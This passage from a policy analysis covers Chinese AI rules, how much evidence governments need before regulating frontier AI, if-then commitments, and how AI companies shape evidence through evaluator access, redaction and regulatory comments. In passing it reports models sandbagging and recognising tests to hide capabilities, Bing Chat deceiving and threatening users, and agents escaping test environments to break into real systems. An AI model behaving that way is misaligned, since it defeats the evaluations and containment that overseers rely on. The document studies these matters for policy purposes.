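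### What is binding in China

Up to the end of 2025, most Chinese texts on frontier risks were advisory, while the binding rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content and services for the public.

| Measure | Legal force | Relevance to frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Security assessments for many public services, mainly to control content |
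| TC260 security requirements, 2024 | Technical guidance, used when companies register services | Brief advice on deception, self-copying and weapons |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024 and 2025 | Not binding | Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force from January 2026 | Binding | A general commitment to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision |
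| Statements of the International Dialogues | Not binding | Red lines and requests to governments and developers |

The 2023 measures have an exemption similar to the EU's. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory during a test, officials would probably have to rely on other laws, such as those on computer crime. The EU and China both wrote their AI rules around products and services, which left similar gaps in how the rules cover developers' testing of their models.

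Advice can carry more weight in China than its legal status suggests. A company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to follow guidance the regulator supports, and officials can tell it privately what they expect. When instructions are private, outsiders cannot check whether the *AI Safety Governance Framework* has led any laboratory to change its tests. The framework is at step four of the five-step scale because it is a voluntary measure, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had gone further.

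### Public duties and private access

Some Chinese decisions leave a partial record. The first draft of the 2023 measures would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After Chinese lawyers and companies criticized this, the final version required companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. The regulator published both texts but not the comments it had received, so readers can't tell whose arguments led to the change.

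Chinese scientists may well have more influence than European ones when the leadership agrees with them, because the officials they advise can direct ministries, laboratories and companies, while the EU's panel advises an office that can enforce the law but not change it. But a Chinese scientist who fails to persuade the leadership has few ways to appeal to the public, which may never learn of the warning.

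In the EU, people can at least find out who the advisers are, see their declared interests, and read many of their opinions. They can also hold the AI Office to a deadline if they know that an alert exists. But they may not learn of an alert, because panel members must keep confidential information secret and the AI Office need not explain why it closed one. The Commission could fix this by announcing each alert and its reasons for closing it, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

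## How much evidence should a government require before it acts?

When the EU's scientific panel warns that a model is dangerous, the AI Office must decide whether the evidence justifies using its powers. Every government that receives such a warning must make a similar judgement, usually without a set procedure. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that AI law must rest on empirical evidence, but that standard does not specify how much evidence is enough.

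Some researchers want strong evidence of a risk before governments take costly measures against it. Others reply that a government that waits for such evidence may never get it, because developers hold much of it and have little reason to share it. Both sides support rules that would make developers share more. They disagree mainly about when a government may restrict what developers build or release.

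### The case for a high standard

On 24 September 2024, while Newsom was still considering SB 1047, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". Researchers disagreed about which risks to put first, whether and when those risks would materialise, and who should be responsible for them. The academics warned that a major law passed amid this disagreement could do more harm than good.

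They cited the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, and said there was "no solid evidence behind these numbers". A threshold in the wrong place burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones.

Legislators can also write a mistake into law and find it hard to remove. Arvind Narayanan, who signed the statement, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor describe this danger in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. For instance, a law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, including both systems that make important decisions about customers and those that only turn scanned pages into text. Companies would then have less reason to adopt even the harmless systems.

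The academics want governments to take some action without waiting for the science. They never define "highly committal", but a ban on releasing certain models would presumably qualify. By contrast, they suggest a registry of capable models and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of harm from real use.

### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. A model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

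*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Narayanan and Kapoor helped to write, sets out a six-step test for models that anyone can download. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. The next two steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and how society defends against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily new defences could reduce the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

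In early 2024, the marginal risk test gave different results for different harms. Attackers already had free tools for finding software flaws, and nobody was known to have used an open model to automate the search, so the marginal risk looked low. The marginal risk was much higher for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to fake such images in Photoshop, but open models let someone with no skill make them of a specific person, and there were already victims.

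When the researchers applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. The six could still be right, but none could show by itself that open models had added to the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools. A government that insisted on such comparisons would have few studies to rely on.

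The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. European transport regulators require that a new system introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. But AI developers have no agreed baseline, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains, and some compare their models with those of competitors. The safety policies of OpenAI and other developers let them judge their safeguards partly by other companies' practices, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under one policy, the marginal risk of another release "is likely low" if similar models are available with few safeguards.

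A developer could use that reasoning to justify almost any release that follows a careless one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each seems acceptable. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5%, for example, the total risk would rise by 63%. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by limiting the total risk as well as each increase.

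*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can estimate the risk of a crime or an attack without language models, largely from historical records, and then estimate how much risk the models add. This does not work in the same way for loss of control, which has no baseline because the risk does not exist without AI. Marginal risk is therefore a good test for misuse, where people use a new tool to do an old kind of harm, but a poor one for dangers that only AI creates.

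### Probabilities of unprecedented events

Advocates of early action often argue that, despite a lack of evidence, governments should treat AI as an urgent danger if experts think there is even a 1% chance that it will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound way to estimate such a probability.

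Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how impacts become rarer as their size increases, so they can estimate the chance of one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how people will govern it.

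That leaves personal judgement, on which experts differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median forecaster put it at 0.38%.

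A good track record does not show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does too, except that he never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Reliably telling which forecaster was better would take roughly 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

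Their other objection is that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Companies and researchers who benefit from open models, for example, could fairly ask why they should give up those models because of a forecast that nobody can justify.

These are good reasons not to treat a single figure as a measurement, but they do not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is weaker, because it is also a forecast about something unprecedented. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. If it does nothing, it is in effect treating the danger as too unlikely, or the remedy as too burdensome, to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that would help across a wide range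 of estimates, including very low ones.

### How a high standard can keep evidence from appearing

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that governments need evidence. But they think the available evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will neglect some dangers.

Evidence is limited partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes.

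Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still associate that group with less favourable words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mainly measure its general ability.

A good safety record can also mislead, because it can hide a serious fault. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers dismiss safety warnings. Casper and colleagues fear that AI could likewise look safe until a disaster happens. Still, many technologies with good records are safe.

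Who does the research also matters. AI fairness research often focuses on Western concerns such as race and gender, and may overlook caste or religious conflict in India. Casper and colleagues also criticise researchers' ties to AI companies and compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics.

Uncertainty about AI's marginal risks can serve as a reason for delay. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. If developers hold the data needed to understand those risks, a government that follows this advice may wait indefinitely.

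### The fifteen objectives

To escape this trap, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule on nutrition labels. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information.

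They propose fifteen evidence-seeking objectives and compare them with the laws and institutions of seven jurisdictions in February 2025.

| Objective | Fully in place |
|---|---|
| 1. A government institute that studies and tests AI | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea |
| 3. Documents on each model's intended behaviour and basic features | EU |
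| 4. Risk assessments by the developer | EU, South Korea |
| 5. Risk assessments by independent outsiders | None |
| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | EU |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | EU |
| 8. Documents on security measures | EU |
| 9. Documents on computing power | None |
| 10. Documents on shutdown procedures | None |
| 11. Full documents for regulators and edited ones for the public | None |
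| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors' | None |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | China |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU |
| 15. Incident reporting | EU |

The EU had met nine objectives and partly met five more. China and South Korea had each met three, with partial measures on several others. Canada, the UK and the US each had only a testing institute. Brazil had met none of the fifteen, though a bill before its legislature would have covered six at least in part.

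The scores are now out of date, especially for the United States, where California requires safety frameworks and incident reports and protects some whistleblowers. They also measure legal requirements rather than compliance. The EU received full marks for incident reporting, but OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required on its agents' interaction with RubyGems.

Most of the objectives require documentation, and Casper and colleagues expect this requirement to change how companies behave. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down known dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Companies can't follow that advice if the law requires the documents, and a company whose records look worse than its competitors' has a reason to improve. The twelfth objective, which no jurisdiction had adopted, would strengthen this effect.

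Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that fifteen duties would burden developers. They reply that leading companies already do much of this work or have promised to. This answer works better for OpenAI than for a smaller company that has never written a risk assessment. The second objection is that the information these duties produce could lead to stricter rules later. They see nothing wrong with that, since legislators would be responding to evidence.

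But a badly designed process rule may collect little evidence. California's incident-reporting law, for example, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Even policies meant to gather evidence depend on some earlier evidence, because legislators need to know something about how AI fails before they can decide what companies should report.

### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025 all seventeen academics who had signed the 2024 statement published more specific advice, joined by three people who had led or written California's expert report. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. Their recommendations are close to Casper and colleagues' programme, but emphasise measuring marginal risk more. They also acknowledged that people had used calls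 for evidence to justify inaction.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also treats policy as a way to speed up scientific understanding. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor support "evidence-seeking policies", along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They want governments to consider how any AI policy would affect the evidence available. Open models, for example, let more researchers study risks, while closed models make it easier to see how people use them.

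The main remaining disagreement is over restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models, because such limits would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society with a single point of failure. They would rather help society withstand misuse, for instance by protecting computer networks. Casper and colleagues treat a lack of scientific understanding as a legitimate reason to postpone a restriction, but not always a sufficient one. A severe and irreversible danger could therefore justify acting on weaker evidence.

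### A simple model of acting and waiting

A simple calculation shows how the standard of evidence should vary with the stakes. Suppose a risk is real with probability p, and a measure costing C would prevent a harm H if it is. If the risk is real, a clear warning comes in time with probability q.

A government that acts now loses C whether or not the risk is real. A government that waits loses nothing if the risk is not real. If the risk is real, it loses C when a warning comes in time for it to adopt the measure, and H otherwise. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p[qC + (1 − q)H], so acting now is better on average when C/H is less than p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

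If a risk has a 10% chance of being real, a government that waits might still get a warning in time to prevent the harm. Suppose the chance of that warning is 50%, the preventive measure costs 1 and the harm is 10. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 0.55, which is less than the cost of acting now, so the government should wait. With these probabilities, acting now is justified only if the harm is more than 19 times the cost of the measure.

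The table keeps the cost of acting at 1 and changes the other numbers.

| Probability the risk is real (p) | Chance of timely warning (q) | Harm (H) | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.55 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.19 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.10 | Act now |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5.05 | Act now |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 1.09 | Act now, narrowly |
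| 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.51 | Wait |

Better monitoring can be valuable even when the government is right to wait. In the first two rows, raising the chance of a timely warning from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the cost of waiting from 0.55 to 0.19, so monitoring that achieves this is worth up to 0.36. That supports the case for evidence-seeking policy, but the value of monitoring depends on how probable the risk is. If the probability were 0.01, the same monitoring would be worth only 0.036. A government therefore needs some reason to take a risk seriously before it pays for monitoring, though a much weaker reason than it needs for a ban.

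For a very large harm, monitoring may not be enough. With a harm of 100 and a 10% risk, acting now still has a slightly lower expected loss than monitoring, even if a timely warning is 90% likely, because the remaining chance of missing the danger adds too much expected harm. This is the strongest argument for acting before the evidence is in, and it applies best to irreversible harms.

The model also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters. If forecasters disagreed about some limited disaster as widely as they did about extinction, with one group at 3% and the other at 0.38%, and the chance of warning were 0.5, the first group would favour acting once the harm exceeded about 66 times the cost, and the second only once it exceeded about 525 times. For extinction itself, some people would consider the harm so vast that the model would favour acting at either figure and at far smaller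 ones, so the decision would no longer depend on evidence about the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward would be infinite.

The model may make waiting look worse than it is, because it assumes that the measure works and that all the losses are known. Early rules can be useless or harmful, and the lost benefits of a medical discovery that a restriction prevented, for example, would be very hard to estimate.

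Other omissions make waiting look better than it may be. The model leaves out false alarms, which could lead a waiting government to pay for a measure it did not need. An emergency measure may also cost more than one the government had time to prepare, and a company may have built its business on a product before the warning comes. The model treats acting and learning as separate, but a rule that makes developers report incidents is an action that also produces evidence. The model also does not show who pays for a measure and who suffers the harm. Because these can be different groups, a developer could reasonably prefer to wait when the public would prefer to act.

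### Rules that wait for a test result

A government can also agree in advance on a response that applies only if a stated result appears. Holden Karnofsky describes such "if-then commitments" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under them, a developer must have certain safeguards if its model has a certain dangerous capability. In a later Carnegie article, he adds that developers would delay deployment if necessary. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to improve its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

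People who disagree about how likely a capability is can still agree on what to do if it appears, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "blueprint" of this kind. Such a rule also saves time. AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years, so a warning may be useless if legislators wait for it before starting work. In the model above, having the response ready raises the chance that a warning comes in time, even if the science is no better.

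So far, developers have used conditional rules more than governments have. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety policies by November 2025, according to the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of their measures were voluntary. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a capability threshold, which is only half of a conditional rule, but puts no duty on developers whose models cross it.

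Clear conditions are hard to write. The Key Update found that many company policies did not link a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they could cause. A company may state what it will do when a model becomes dangerous without giving a measurable sign that it has.

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that promise, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic (2026) based the new version on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet.

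Anthropic had hoped that the whole industry could use fixed thresholds to decide when to act. Instead, it faced what it called a "zone of ambiguity" over them, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. Competition was another problem, since a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. A law could address this by binding every developer in its jurisdiction, but its thresholds would need to be clearer than Anthropic's.

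People can also reinterpret a condition once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes triggers people might have set in 2020, such as an AI system appearing to deceive its makers. The post claims that models have since done these things or come close, and concludes that companies should now pause. But a contrived laboratory experiment could meet a trigger as broad as "appears to deceive", and that may not justify halting an industry. A useful trigger must specify the test and the score, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether a model has reached that score.

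Even a precise trigger fails if the test is unreliable. Models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts, which makes them look more capable than they are. They may also perform worse than they could, which researchers call "sandbagging" and have observed in experiments. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly recognise tests.

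Suppose a test would catch nine in ten dangerous models, but half of such models detect the test and hide what they can do. The chance of a timely warning would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and officials who trusted the test would not know it had fallen. With a 10% risk and a harm of 10, the average loss from waiting would rise from 0.19 to about 0.60, slightly more than with no special test and a 50% chance of warning.

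One partial remedy is to apply the safeguards unless tests can rule out the danger. Several companies took this approach to biological weapons in 2025. The burden of an inconclusive test then falls on the developer, who is best placed to improve the test. This does not help if a model hides a capability so well that the test seems to rule out the danger, so governments would also need triggers that do not depend on tests, such as incidents in real use.

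A single test before release is especially inadequate for open-weight models because other people can modify them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. Regulators could learn about new dangers from these evaluations, but they could not withdraw the model.

### Which disputed risks have gained direct evidence since 2024?

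When the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, there was only partial evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale effects on jobs. The evidence has since grown on all four, though by very different amounts.

Researchers can now use employment records to study whether AI affects jobs, but the American and Danish figures conflict. The dispute has moved from whether there is any sign of harm to how far the harm extends and whether AI is the cause.

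Direct evidence that AI models help people carry out biological attacks is still weak. Two studies in 2024 found that language models did not give people significantly more access to the information needed for an attack than the internet did. Companies added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without proof that a model had helped anyone. Bengio and colleagues also say it is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment holds attackers back.

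Evidence about loss of control has grown much more. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still relied largely on experiments and judged that current systems could not permanently escape human control. That summer, AI agents left their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. These incidents are direct evidence that containment can fail and that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but not that people would be unable to regain control, the outcome that worries researchers most.

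The evidence has changed most on cyberattacks. In 2024, no attackers were known to use open models to automate the search for software flaws. By early 2026, criminals and state-associated groups were using general-purpose AI in real operations, and an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That July, even an open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed a simulated network attack once. A government can no longer justify inaction on AI-assisted hacking by calling the danger hypothetical.

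A government could still doubt that a particular restriction would help. Defenders use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure which side will gain more. Limiting access to these models might therefore leave some systems less secure. To choose between restricting the models and giving defenders earlier access, officials need evidence about how well each measure works, but there is much less evidence about that than about the danger.

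## How far does the AI industry shape the evidence that governments see?

Officials depend on AI companies for much of the evidence they need. The companies own the models, employ many of the people who study them and know which safeguards have failed. This could lead to information capture, in which a regulated industry influences rules by controlling the information regulators rely on or flooding them with it.

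Companies could shape the evidence by deciding who may examine their models, paying researchers, supplying information to officials, and spending on lobbying and elections. Their control is clearest over access to models. There is much less sign that they flood federal agencies with technical material, at least in public.

### Access to models

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. That risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone.

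In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outside evaluators the employee-like access it had promised, starting with six staff from METR. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

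AI companies can strongly shape the available evidence by redacting it. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

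That is a respectable reason, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development could itself be dangerous. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure which was right. Other experts, who never saw it, might have interpreted it differently. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

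*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report that only an evaluator with inside access could have noticed. The public version, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and said this was probably too high, but accepted that the real speed-up might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numbers hardly differ, but an official who read only the public version would have been more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

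OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

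These terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but praises its choice of evaluators and notes that it let them in voluntarily. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo may be able to tell readers that its view was incomplete.

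Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable personal ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit.

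Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced METR's terms. METR's right to publish partly answers the criticism, because a critical report could embarrass Anthropic even if METR cannot order it to do anything. But METR still has less authority than a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot remove. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement, so governments that rely on METR's findings depend on Anthropic's continued consent.

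### Who pays the researchers

Technology companies also produce or fund much of the research on AI. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. They also cite *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company.

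Company money can influence the evidence without changing any result, because it can affect which questions researchers ask. Casper and colleagues describe an analysis that found that 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. They suspect that the field tends to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. The analysis cannot show that company money caused this emphasis, since engineers in any field tend to write about making things work.

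Casper and colleagues criticize the 2024 statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* for not disclosing that five of its seventeen signatories had ties to for-profit companies. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. Five days after the statement appeared, Governor Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would advise California on frontier models.

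In October 2024 the signatories added a note to the article, stating that several of them had affiliations they had not listed and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues were not satisfied because the note did not name the companies.

Casper and colleagues are right that readers should have been told about these interests, especially in an article meant to influence legislators. An undisclosed interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Casper and colleagues raised no such objection to the other twelve of the seventeen signatories, who endorsed the same text. They also discussed their own paper with two of the signatories, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, whom they thank for it.

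Anthropic asks that its evaluators not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Applying that rule to everyone who advises governments would exclude many of the people who know most about AI, including the company employees on the UN panel. Requiring advisers to disclose such ties publicly would exclude far fewer experts.

### What companies send to federal agencies

Anyone can send evidence to a US agency by commenting on a proposed rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 that companies with more resources could gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in comments on AI policy.

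The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight AI-related terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, the files for proposed rules or requests for information, from ten agencies. Each docket clearly concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, along with mass-campaign duplicates and files they could not read. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

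The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from the whole collection, and tested it on 101 documents they had annotated by hand. Before annotating those documents, four people marked a separate sample of six comments and agreed well on where the citations began and ended. In the test, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and 80% to 82% of the citations it extracted were correct. These errors would distort the comparison between groups only if they were more common in some groups' comments than in others'.

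The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, government resources, legal sources and websites. They classified most of them using simple rules and academic databases. A second model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to identify the remaining 2,714. The researchers kept its high-confidence answers, which covered half of these sources, and coded the rest themselves. They checked 623 of the high-confidence answers and found that 620 were correct.

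The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source that businesses cited in a comment of the same length. The statistical model also adjusted for organisations that commented repeatedly and for dockets that invited more citations. A dagger marks a difference from businesses that was not statistically significant.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources | Websites |
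|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† | 1.52† |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† | 1.63† |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Businesses mainly cited websites, with 83% fewer citations to research articles. Tran and colleagues write that universities, governments and civil society all cited more research and legal sources than businesses did, but their figures fully support this only for civil society. Universities cited far more research than businesses but not clearly more legal sources, and the estimate for government bodies was too uncertain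 to tell whether the claim holds for them.

Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. Businesses and the other groups did not differ reliably in this share.

Many kinds of commenters cited their own research, not only businesses. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. The researchers' figures show that universities cited themselves most often, although the researchers suggest at one point that businesses did. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% of universities'.

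### What the comments can and cannot show

Business comments contained less evidence than those from any other type of organisation, which counts against the idea that companies capture agencies by flooding them with evidence through comments alone.

Businesses also cited less research in total than civil society or universities did, even though they sent the most comments. The study counted 748 research works cited by businesses, 1,302 by civil society and 1,146 by universities. These totals matter because the earlier comparison holds length constant, while Wagner's concern was sheer volume. A company could cite few sources per page and still overwhelm an agency with pages, but the totals do not suggest that businesses did this with research.

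A study that counts companies and trade associations separately may make the industry as a whole look less well prepared than it is. Trade associations usually represent companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations citing the law.

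Citations also miss some kinds of information. A developer might describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and regulators could find that more useful than ten academic papers. The researchers left out supplementary attachments, so they didn't count studies that a company attached but didn't cite.

The study cannot show what companies tell officials in private. It also cannot show who influenced the final rules, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. Research on other fields has found that businesses can have disproportionate influence on final rules, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

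### Brokers and advocates

Tran and colleagues use the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s distinction between issue advocates, who narrow the policy options, and honest brokers, who widen them. They classify businesses as issue advocates because businesses cited little outside evidence and relied more on their own standing and experience. They call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups drew on every kind of source. Universities and government bodies come closer to a third role in Pielke's scheme, the science arbiter, who answers factual questions within their expertise.

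The data do not fully support these labels, because the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported. A campaign group could cite research, law and news articles that all support the same ban, while a company that cites little might set out several workable options. The researchers' result about self-citation also suggests that these roles describe particular organisations better than whole sectors. An official would do better to check whether a comment includes evidence against the policy it recommends.

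Tran and colleagues also note that companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" but submit little evidence themselves, and they suggest that such calls may be a delaying tactic. The mismatch does not prove that motive, because a company that opposes a rule may think the government should have to produce the evidence.

### Lobbying

In 2025 Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

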